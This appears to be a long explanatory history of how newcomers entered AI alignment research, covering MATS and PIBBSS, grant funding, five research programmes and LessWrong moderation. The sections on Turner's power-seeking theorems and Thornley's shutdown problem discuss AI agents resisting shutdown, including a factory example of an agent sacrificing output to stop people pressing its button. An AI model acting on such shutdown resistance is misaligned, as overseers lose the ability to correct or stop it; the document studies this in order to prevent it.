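PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) started a summer fellowship in 2022 that paired researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and economics with alignment mentors. The fellows were new to alignment but already experts in another field. A senior scientist from outside alignment later argued for a similar approach in a comment on Wentworth's post. The scientist argued that insiders in a young field share the same tools and assumptions, so they explore only a small part of the possibilities. Outsiders lack the insiders' knowledge but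 don't share their mistakes, so collaboration could help with both problems. The scientist acknowledged a personal interest in the suggestion, having found few chances to take part at that level.

adamShimi, whose division of the field into conceptual and applied work came up earlier, announced an incubator called Refine in April 2022. It was meant for people with unusual conceptual ideas that existing researchers weren't pursuing. In Wentworth's terms, it was an attempt to find bets that were independent of one another. It ran for a single cohort that year.

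MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has grown into a much larger program. It chooses its mentors, who then pick their own scholars, often with demanding written questions or tests. In the winter of 2023–24 it took 63 of 429 applicants, about 15 percent. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from under 3 percent to 33 percent. Most scholars spent the main phase in Berkeley, where they wrote a research plan, worked on a project and presented the results. Kosoy was one of the mentors, as was Caspar Oesterheld, who had also won money in the AI Alignment Prize.

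MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programs, up to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29 percent were doing independent alignment research. Since starting the program, 68 percent of those who replied had published something on alignment, most often a LessWrong post.

The 78 percent who were still working on alignment are a share of survey respondents only, and over half of the alumni didn't answer. The 72 respondents were 46 percent of alumni, which implies a total of about 157, and 56 of them reported doing alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were. It is likely below 78 percent, since people who have left a field probably answer such surveys less often.

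The survey also had no control group. MATS picks people who are able and keen to work on alignment, and some would have done so without it. As a rough indication of how many, 24 percent of scholars asked in the winter 2023–24 program said they would otherwise have spent that winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said they would have done it with one. MATS could still have made a substantial difference, but these numbers are not enough to estimate its size. Comparing scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

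When alumni were asked what had been most valuable or a significant part of the value, 82 percent named the other scholars and 72 percent named mentorship. One person said that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, exists because of MATS. A founder of Timaeus, where Daniel Murfet now works, thought that something like its agenda would have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. But one alumnus left feeling that there was no place for them in the field, and another regretted losing time they would have spent becoming a better engineer.

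### From arguments to experiments

Wentworth's mentees in 2022 practiced by arguing about whole plans for alignment. In the winter of 2023–24, more than half of the presentations at MATS were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A newcomer in this field can run an experiment and learn the same day that they were wrong. MATS paid a company to test the programming skills of applicants who wanted to work with some of its empirical research mentors.

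This fits a move from conceptual to empirical work, but one cohort can't establish a trend. MATS wanted less interpretability in its next programs, and it kept mentors such as Kosoy, whose work is mostly mathematics. The topics depend heavily on which mentors the program chooses, so they are weak evidence of what newcomers would pick for themselves.

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* complained that newcomers were paying far too much attention to language models. It cited a prediction by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that within five years nobody would be using language models that write one word at a time. Such models are still widely used in late 2026, so the newcomers seem to have chosen sensibly. The letter's more general warning still has some merit, because someone who has only learned to run experiments on today's models may struggle to judge another bridge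 assumption, that the results apply to different models.

### Paying independent researchers

Someone who doesn't join an organization after a program like MATS needs another source of money. In 2021, funding could be easy to find. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that he would earn about $90,000 that year while setting his own agenda. Each grant application took him about a day, and an answer usually came within a month. He had never been to graduate school. He quit his data science job in late 2018, tried several things, and got his first alignment grant about a year later.

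Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best source of such grants. Based on a conversation with one of its managers, he described three ways to get one. An applicant could show a real understanding of the alignment problem in the application, which was rare, have a reference from someone the managers trusted, or point to good writing online. He expected online writing to be the main route for newcomers.

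This made forum posts unusually important. A self-taught person with no degree or contacts could get paid on the strength of them, as Wentworth had. But the managers found these unrefereed arguments as hard to judge as everyone else did. Wentworth thought the most common mistake was having no explanation of what the main obstacles to alignment were or how the proposed work would help with them. He thought most people who could explain this clearly did get funding. He also advised newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lacked, as he had with economics and systems biology. He warned that somebody had probably already thought of any idea built only from programming and some machine learning.

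A year later, in a comment on Wentworth's post about bad ideas, another researcher, David Manheim, claimed that practically anyone promising who wanted to work on alignment full time could already get a few months of funding to learn. When someone asked how he defined "promising", he didn't answer.

Independent research on grants was never a secure living. MATS alumni who worked alone described it as grueling and lonely, and one found relying on short-term grants too stressful to continue. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 program were more likely to see funding as an obstacle at the end than at the start, although most other obstacles had shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth had recommended above all other grantmakers, closed in 2026.

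## 2018 to 2026: what became of five independent research programmes

Some newcomers worked on a single idea for years, supported by grants, a doctoral stipend or a university salary. Five of them published enough for a reader to trace the idea from an early forum post to a later result. When they started working on alignment, Alexander Turner was a doctoral student in computer science, John Wentworth a data scientist, Vanessa Kosoy a mathematics graduate working in software, Tamsin Leake a programmer and blogger, and Elliott Thornley a philosopher.

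### Turner: side effects and power

Turner started his doctorate at Oregon State University in 2016. Alongside it, he taught himself alignment by working through MIRI's research guide and many mathematics textbooks. He later found an adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, who let him work on AI safety.

Turner's early work was about side effects. Nobody can list everything a cleaning robot mustn't break, so he wanted a general penalty for actions with big consequences. Other researchers had measured impact by how much the state of the world changed. Turner thought they should measure changes in what an agent can achieve. For example, a bomb exploding in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but hardly affects anyone's ability to get what they want. His method gives the AI a set of randomly generated extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could achieve them. In 2018, his forum post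 *Towards a New Impact Measure* presented this as "a closed-form solution to low impact" that also seemed to remove much of an AI's drive to protect itself and acquire resources.

The method worked in small grid worlds and, in a 2020 paper, in a larger simulation where the AI had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns that nobody had told it to avoid. This was a real result but much smaller than promised in the post, and by 2022 Turner considered the method pointless for aligning very advanced AI.

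Turner's earlier work gave him a way to measure how many goals an agent could achieve from its current state. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021, said that Turner's work tended to focus on the range of goals AI agents can achieve. Turner used the measure to examine a claim that AI safety writers had made for years without much proof, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gain power.

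He argues by counting. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which leads to a fork where it can pick any of three end states, A, B or C. The agent stays in its end state forever and cares only about the reward there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then assigned to the four end states, including shutdown, in every possible order.

| End state with the highest reward | Number of orders | Best first move |
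|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Left |
| A | 6 | Right |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |

Right is the better move in 18 of the 24 orders. The choice of numbers doesn't matter much. If a set of rewards makes left strictly better, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A makes right better. Each order that favors left has its own partner that favors right, so at least as many orders favor right as left.

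Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. It covers choices where the futures open to the agent after one move include a relabeled copy of the futures open after another. They defined the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

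where $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over many reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

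The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If death leads to a single "game over" screen and survival can lead to thousands of other endings, most reward functions favor staying alive, even those very different from the game's real score.

The theorem applies to an optimal agent that can see its whole environment, which has finitely many states. Even then, gaining power isn't always the best choice. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal companion to the paper, Turner gave an environment and a skewed distribution of rewards for which a dead end is best about 91 percent of the time. Turner and colleagues also conjectured but didn't prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

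Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, told Turner in a forum exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. He argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive success, would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, and that this doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner answered that physicists start with a spherical cow and add the details later. Ngo replied that some simplified models make people understand the real thing less well. Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made Turner's own work much less useful.

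In May 2023 Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward. In training, reward controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the network just did, and the network doesn't have to adopt reward as its goal. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't show what training will produce. In 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the NeurIPS paper.

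Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave an example, which Turner took up, of how badly such counts can fail. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new sums, but trained networks do learn to add.

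*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) turns the count against the conclusion drawn from it. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland adds ten end states to the left branch of the example above, in place of shutdown, left is now best for 10 out of every 13 ways of placing the highest reward. Either designers can make most AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

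Thorstad also objects that an agent can find power useful without trying to seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that an AI would lack such scruples, and the theorem doesn't address this.

None of these critics found a mistake in the proof. Turner and Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to agents that are far from optimal, as long as changing their goal can redirect their behavior. Philosophers still cite the original, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it among sympathetic treatments of the idea that many agents would seek power. Turner left this kind of theory for experiments on neural networks in late 2022 and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

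### Wentworth: natural abstractions

Wentworth wanted to know whether an AI would think in concepts that people recognize. He proposed that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature". He called this the natural abstraction hypothesis and developed it in a long series of LessWrong posts. If it is true, engineers might be able to find one of those concepts inside an AI and aim the AI's goals at it. He started from the idea that most details of a thing don't matter far away. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what matters from a few numbers such as the temperature.

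In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long forum review of the programme. They split the hypothesis into separate claims and wrote out some of the mathematics more carefully. Their main complaint was that Wentworth's theorems didn't support the most important claim, that different minds will end up with the same abstractions. They also wanted tighter definitions, more experiments and a clearer account of how the programme would help with alignment.

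Wentworth's later work with David Lorell answers part of this. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they asked when one agent can be sure that its concept can be translated into another agent's terms. A latent is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation.* Once you know the latent, seeing one part of the world gives you no further information about the other part.
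- *Redundancy.* You can work out the latent from either part alone.

If two newspapers have the same date but unrelated stories, the date is a natural latent. You can read it off either paper, and once you know it, neither paper helps you guess what else is in the other.

Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the date, while Bob explains the match between the papers in some other way. Bob's explanation has to account for everything the papers have in common, including the date, so anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's. This holds for any latent that satisfies mediation, as long as Bob and Alice make the same predictions about the papers.

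The converse also holds. Bob could use the entire text of either paper as his latent, which would be clumsy but would satisfy mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, she must be able to work out her latent from either paper alone, which is the redundancy condition. So only natural latents come with this guarantee.

Real concepts rarely fit exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell proved that the result still holds approximately when the errors are small. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, whereas a fair coin flip has one bit. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows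 the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. If the two newspapers print the same photo on half of all days and unrelated photos on the rest, the date no longer explains everything they share, and nobody can tell from one paper whether today's photo is in the other. The theorem doesn't settle whether "honesty" or "what this person wants" is more like the date or the photo, which would be very useful to know. It also doesn't cover parts of the world where an AI predicts better than people do, because it assumes the two agents make the same predictions.

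Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. This is encouraging, but it is far from a guarantee that the same holds for the concepts that matter for safety.

The newer work is also precise enough for other people to find mistakes in it. In 2025 the pair posted a proof about whether approximate redundancy survives when someone redraws a latent at random. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. About two months after the original post, Lorell published a proof of a similar result that used a different measure of distance between probability distributions. The Long-Term Future Fund was one of two funders of the natural latents paper.

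### Kosoy: infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy wanted a different kind of guarantee. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its belief among them as evidence comes in. Most theorems about how well such an agent learns assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. But an AI is a small part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it.

In August 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing a series of dense technical posts on what they called infra-Bayesianism. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a whole set *K* of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent values each policy π by its worst case over the set,

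$$V(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[U \mid \pi\big]$$

and picks the policy with the highest value.

Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. If the walker knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, leaving the umbrella has an expected value between 4 and 7. A Bayesian who treats every chance in that range as equally likely would use the average, 0.45, get 5.5, and leave it. Under Kosoy's rule, the walker considers only the worst case, which is 4 for leaving the umbrella, and so takes it.

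Sets of distributions also let an agent learn part of a pattern without predicting the rest. Suppose an agent sees a stream of zeros and ones in which every second digit follows a simple rule, while the others come from a process too complicated to model. Every individual distribution on the agent's list may be wrong. But the set of all distributions in which every second digit follows the rule contains the true one, so the agent can learn the rule and rely on it.

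Kosoy and Appel also wanted agents that could handle predictors, the problem that led Wei Dai to updateless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to leave a visible $1,000 behind. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both a full box and an empty one, but assigns infinite reward to any case where the predictor is wrong. Because the agent plans for the worst case, those cases don't affect its choice.

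| | Box is full | Box is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Predictor wrong: infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Predictor wrong: infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent leaves the $1,000. The trick is ingenious, but it depends on someone having written the predictor's accuracy into the hypothesis.

Few people were in a position to criticize infra-Bayesianism. David Matolcsi, who spent three and a half months on it as a MATS scholar, published a mostly critical review in 2023. He reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the original posts. The worst-case rule also can't distinguish between actions when a hypothesis allows anything to happen, because every action then has the same terrible worst case.

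The later papers are in a form that learning theorists can check. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) starts from a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In her version, each machine has a set of possible odds, and an adversary may choose from that set on every play. Regret is the difference between what the best machine guarantees and what the gambler gets. Kosoy gave an algorithm, proved an upper limit on its regret, and proved for some cases a minimum regret that no algorithm can avoid.

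She and Appel extended this to longer chains of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). One of their examples is a hypothesis that recommends a single action in each situation. It promises only that

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f + r] \ge c$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *f* is a score for the situation that comes next, and *c* is a guaranteed minimum. It makes no prediction at all about any other action. An agent could learn to rely on such advice without understanding the rest of its world. MIRI and ARIA, a British government research agency, were among the funders.

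Other people have begun to use infra-Bayesianism. Brittany Gelb wrote introductions to it in 2025, which should help more people understand it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents built on the theory with standard ones. The result is encouraging but less surprising than it may sound, since only the infra-Bayesian agents are designed to do well in the worst case. It is still unclear how to get worst-case guarantees for a system as large as a modern language model.

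### Leake: question-answer counterfactual intervals

After taking part in Refine, the 2022 incubator for unusual conceptual ideas, Leake founded a small organization, Orthogonal. Its plan was to write down a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that would pursue whatever mathematical goal people gave it.

Leake's candidate for the goal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). She developed it as an alternative to an earlier proposal in which the AI works out mathematically who its user is and what that user values. She thought it was hard to predict whether such mathematics would pick out the right part of a person's mind.

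QACI instead uses two files. A person receives one containing a question and, after an interval of thought, saves another containing an answer. The AI's goal is set by what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The imagined person can pass notes to further imagined copies of the interval, so a short period of thought can grow into a very long one before the final answer. One supporter argued that this avoids having to define things like diamonds or strawberries, because a file is an exact string of bits and so should be easier to specify.

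Isolating the file is still difficult. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* relies on a "carver", a function that splits a world into the file and everything else, so that the AI can replace the file with another. Leake expected carvings to return garbage in the vast majority of worlds, but hoped the ones that worked would together produce a signal stronger than the noise.

Whether they would depends on how the garbage answers are distributed. Suppose one carving in a million gives the right answer, while the rest scatter evenly over a trillion wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about a trillionth of the total weight, and the right one gets a million times more. But if one carving in 100,000 gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets ten times the weight of the right one. QACI needs an argument that errors won't cluster like this.

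In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote the whole definition in mathematical notation and believed they had filled in "most critical details". This was a considerable improvement on the usual forum proposal and would pass much of the check on definitions, but it does worse on the other checks. Nobody proved that the formula picks out the intended file, and nobody can run it to find out, because it ranges over possible worlds. The problem of locating the file has its own heading in *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*. The other half of the plan is an AI that reliably pursues a formula, which would be a major breakthrough by itself.

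Supporters also accepted that QACI gives power to whoever is in the interval. If that person wanted a universe full of diamonds, a working QACI would create one. Leake's group published mainly on Orthogonal's website and discussed the work on its Discord server. The effort produced a set of definitions, but there is little sign that it led to theorems or experiments, or that other researchers built on it.

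### Thornley: agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley has a doctorate in philosophy, and his proposal draws on that training. He had already shown that the usual coherence arguments don't account for the completeness axiom, and he used this gap in a design for AI that doesn't resist shutdown.

In *Philosophical Studies* he first proved why the problem is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of his theorems, about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. It has six assumptions:

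1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a result it likes better.
4. It satisfies a weakened version of the Independence axiom.
5. It plans by reasoning backward from its last choice.
6. It cares about what results from tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

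Such an agent compares what it expects if someone presses the button with what it expects if nobody does, and acts on its preference. Suppose a factory AI expects to make 100 more units if it keeps running and 40 if people shut it down. It would give up as many as 59 units to stop them. Its designers could try to make it indifferent by crediting it with 60 extra units for a shutdown. But then a new order for a single unit would give it a reason to resist again, and too large a credit would give it a reason to get itself shut down.

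Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can persist when one option improves slightly. Just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, an extra unit needn't settle the choice between a short run and a long one. Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer making 50 units by noon to making 40 by noon, but would have no preference between 40 by noon and 100 by midnight. It would still have a reason to work well, but no reason to give anything up for more time. He later proved that this condition, together with some others, leads an agent to ignore the probabilities of runs of different lengths when deciding what to do.

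Wentworth and Lorell raised a serious difficulty for designs of this sort in 2023. They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose one deal gives the first member +10 and the second −1, and another gives −1 and +10. If each member vetoes the deal it would lose from, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept both deals, each gains 9. The committee then acts as if it were maximizing the sum of its members' utilities, and its preferences no longer have gaps. A capable AI might close the gaps in its own preferences for similar reasons, and then it might care about shutdown again. That depends on whether the AI would ever make such an agreement with itself, which nobody has settled.

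Unlike QACI, the idea was simple enough to test on a small scale. Thornley and four colleagues trained agents in grid worlds where they could collect coins and press a button to delay shutdown. The reward for a run depended on the share of available coins the agent collected, but shrank each time the agent repeated a run length it had already chosen. If each repeat cuts the reward by a tenth, an agent that collects every coin it can and always picks the long run earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 over two runs. An agent that collects just as well but picks a length at random each time earns 1.95 on average. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate between lengths.

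The trained agents chose between the lengths almost at random and still collected nearly all the coins available at each length. Agents with an ordinary reward chose whichever length offered more coins. This shows that a training method can produce the intended behavior in a toy world. An agent that knows what a shutdown button is and can plan around it would be a much harder test.

Other researchers have taken up the problem in Thornley's terms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models it as a game in which a human signals both what they want and whether the machine should shut down. It calls for incomplete preferences and for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so it drops the Continuity axiom as well as Completeness.

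### Comparing the five

| Idea | Author's training | Collaborators | Early critics | A claim that could be refuted | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Doctoral student in computer science, self-taught in alignment | Adviser and other alignment researchers | Ngo | Yes, a theorem | Philosophers and later theorems |
| Natural latents | Data scientist, no graduate school | Lorell | Chan, Lang and Jenner | Yes, and readers refuted a related proof | Readers who checked the proofs |
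| Infra-Bayesianism | Mathematics degree, software work | Appel | Matolcsi | Yes, limits on regret | Introductions and experiments |
| QACI | Self-taught | Persson | Forum commenters | Not yet | Little sign of any |
| Incomplete preferences | Doctorate in philosophy | Four co-authors on the experiments | Wentworth and Lorell | Yes, theorems and experiments | Papers on shutdown |

Of the five programmes, only Leake's QACI produced no results, and only QACI had no smaller result that could succeed or fail before the whole plan did. Kosoy's goal was about as distant as Leake's, but she could prove something about slot machines along the way. Formal training doesn't explain the difference, since Wentworth never went to graduate school and Kosoy had no doctorate. Collaborators don't explain it either, because all five programmes had them.

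A claim can be refutable without being relevant. Turner's theorem passed every check of its mathematics, but he came to regard years of work on it as misdirected. An objection to the bridge assumption changed his mind, though Ngo had raised that objection with him long before he accepted it.

Five cases can suggest such patterns but can't establish them, and these five are a biased sample because people remember them only after their authors kept going, wrote a great deal and found readers. The table leaves out the ordinary failed proposal, a post or two that nobody answered. Even QACI, which got the least far of the five, had an organization, a website and a co-author. All five projects had a collaborator and a critic, but if 200 forgotten projects by other newcomers had them too, having both would be almost no guide to a project's chances. To find out what helps, someone would have to start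 from a list of newcomers made before anyone knew how they would do, such as the entrants to one of the contests, and follow all of them.

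## 2023 and 2024: the influx after ChatGPT and the screening of first posts

Until 2023, nearly anyone who wrote a readable alignment proposal could publish it on LessWrong. Moderators often let through newcomers' posts that they thought were bad, then voted them down. They became much stricter when the number of newcomers rose sharply. Many measures of activity on the site peaked in 2023, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 post by the organization that runs it. The post attributes the spike largely to the launch of ChatGPT and to two pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky: a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and an article in *TIME* magazine.

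Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, announced the first changes in April 2023 in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He thought many new arrivals wanted to discuss AI but had little interest in the forum's standards of reasoning. From then on, new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Users would also need some karma, the total of the votes they had received, before they could vote. Arnold hadn't settled the threshold, but expected it to be between 1 and 10. By May, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators were reviewing every newcomer's first post and first comment before publication.

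Deciding how strict to be was harder. In *LW moderation* (2023), the lead moderator, who posts as Ruby, sketched a scale from 0 for spam to 7 for work by the very best researchers. The moderators had been accepting anything at level 2 or above, with level 2 meaning earnest or reasonably well written. Ruby expected to raise the minimum to somewhere between 2.5 and 4. At level 3 a post isn't badly wrong or confused, and at level 4 it also goes beyond introductory questions.

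Ruby argued that the right standard depends on how many people are arriving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 first posts come in each day and 2 are good.

| Policy | Good posts published | Bad posts published |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accept 90% of good posts and 20% of bad ones | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Strict: accept 60% of good posts and 5% of bad ones | 1.2 | 0.9 |

At this volume the lenient policy looks better, since readers can tolerate three or four bad posts a day and the strict policy rejects 40 percent of the good posts. With ten times as many submissions, the lenient policy would publish 36 bad posts a day and the strict policy would publish 9. Ruby thought the forum might have to accept losing good work at that volume. The moderators were already debating whether the number of newcomers would double by the end of the year or grow fivefold.

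### What moderators wanted from a first post

Arnold told newcomers to think of a first post as "something like an admissions-essay". He said the first three or so sentences should make clear who the post was for and what its main point was, and if possible give the best evidence for that point, because a moderator with many posts to read that day had little time for each. Fiction and long manifestos were therefore likely to be rejected. Arnold admitted that he had written some poor manifestos himself, and suggested building a reputation with shorter posts first. Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many of them.

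He recommended that someone whose AI post had fallen short do about 16 hours of background reading and then about 4 hours of serious thinking. In those 4 hours they should find a smaller question they couldn't answer, make some progress on it, and write that up. He didn't promise that this would make anyone a good fit for the field, only that a moderator could then judge whether it was a good use of their time. He was happy to lose confused newcomers who wouldn't put in the 20 hours, which was far less than the 100 hours one outsider had set aside for the problem of the guarded vault. His advice was more useful than telling people to read more, because an answer to a small question is easier to check than a plan for all of alignment. Vladimir Slepnev had given entrants to the AI Alignment Prize much the same advice.

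### The draft list of failures

Arnold also started a list of common failures in AI posts so that he could refer newcomers to it.

The first was the AI that doesn't do anything. It can't hurt anyone, but Arnold called it "a very expensive rock". Other people will still build AI that does things, so the author has to explain how building the harmless one makes the world safer than building nothing. Rohin Shah's twitching robot is an example. It may be safe, but that doesn't help with the machines that are dangerous.

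The second was a goal stated in English with no way to make a system follow it. Arnold objected that nobody knew how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal, and that a simple sentence hides many assumptions. For example, "protect people from harm" leaves open whether the AI may lock someone indoors to prevent a car accident, or lie to them to spare their feelings. A human listener fills in the answers without noticing, but the proposer has to explain how the AI would come to fill them in the same way, including in situations nobody anticipated.

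Arnold noted that the first of these objections wasn't completely settled. As he understood it, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report on the vault problem, expected existing training methods to produce AI that could do moderately complicated things. Xu was right, since language models in 2026 carry out long tasks from instructions in plain English. The objection still applies when people can't tell whether the system did what they meant, as with the diamond in the vault.

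Arnold was also tired of posts that dismissed the whole subject. He thought it fairly reasonable for someone who had only seen the *TIME* article to suspect a doomsday cult, but the forum had already received a lot of posts saying so. He acknowledged that critics might find the debate frustrating because there are many separate arguments for catastrophe, and refuting one doesn't refute the others. Even so, he would have been excited to see someone refute a single item on Yudkowsky's list. He didn't strongly disagree with posts arguing that alignment was hopeless, but he found most of them badly argued too.

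A commenter on his announcement gave two more examples of arguments that members had answered many times. The first is that general intelligence can't exist because of the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the problems people care about are a tiny and unusually orderly selection, and human brains already handle many of them, so the theorems don't rule out general intelligence. The second is that people can just unplug a dangerous computer. That works only if they notice the danger in time and the AI hasn't already found a way to stop them. Researchers study shutdown because a capable AI might have a reason to prevent it.

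Ruby mentioned a third, that a really smart AI would realize it shouldn't be evil. A smart AI might well understand what people call evil, but it wouldn't necessarily care. Some philosophers think that moral understanding brings the motivation to act on it. A newcomer could write a good post defending that view, but many proposals take it for granted.

### Rejections in public

The moderators soon began publishing what they had rejected, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains why. Letting bad posts through and relying on votes wasted the time of everyone who opened them, but blocking posts left the decision to a few people who made mistakes and often disagreed. With a public log, the moderators could block posts and still let others check their judgment. The log omits the author's username and usually gives a reason for the rejection. Anyone who disagreed could write to the moderators,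 raise the matter in a monthly discussion thread or publish a post about it.

Moderators chose from a set of standard reasons and often added their own comments. Besides "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", the reasons included ignoring earlier discussion and not making the main point clear at the start. "Confusion / muddled reasoning" covered unjustified premises, conclusions that don't follow from them, and a complete misunderstanding of how language models work. These three faults correspond closely to the second, third and fourth checks on a formal proposal. The first check, defining terms, came under "missing some rationality basics". A standard reason identifies the type of mistake but not its location, so it is much less useful to the author than a referee's report.

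Some newcomers may still have preferred screening to the old system. One, whose early posts had drawn downvotes and critical comments, told Ruby that a clear rejection would have been better than "a death by a thousand cuts", especially if it came with friendly advice.

In June 2023, the moderators introduced automatic limits on how often people who had passed the first review could post and comment. Arnold's *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the thresholds as they stood in January 2025. A user with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 or below, the limit fell to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The harshest limit, one comment a week, required downvotes from at least five people, so that one angry reader couldn't impose it. The forum later added separate rules for text written by AI.

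### The Alignment Forum

A newcomer who got a post onto LessWrong still couldn't post directly on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that the same team launched in 2018. The sites share content in one direction: everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* describes a trial period in which only members invited by a few administrators could post or comment on the forum itself.

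Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), this was meant to bring in new people, because the site would automatically recommend a person to the moderators if members often promoted and voted for their work. LessWrong displays two karma scores, one combining votes from both sites and one counting only Alignment Forum votes.

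In practice, it was hard to tell what got someone into the Alignment Forum. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a newly approved member asked for an explanation. A moderator replied that they had gone through a batch of old applications before an event and approved three or four people. The usual routes were to write good comments on LessWrong, to have done alignment work that the moderator recognized and thought good, or to attend certain events. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had between 50 and 100 members by 2021, and doing good alignment research for a living didn't guarantee a place.

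In 2021 a doctoral student who worked on interpretability published a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied for membership three times and never received an answer, and wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier. A co-author who was already a member had to post their joint review of interpretability research, and the student couldn't reply to comments on the forum's version of it. The student warned that machine-learning researchers would take the field less seriously if they learned that joining the discussion meant going through a rationality forum.

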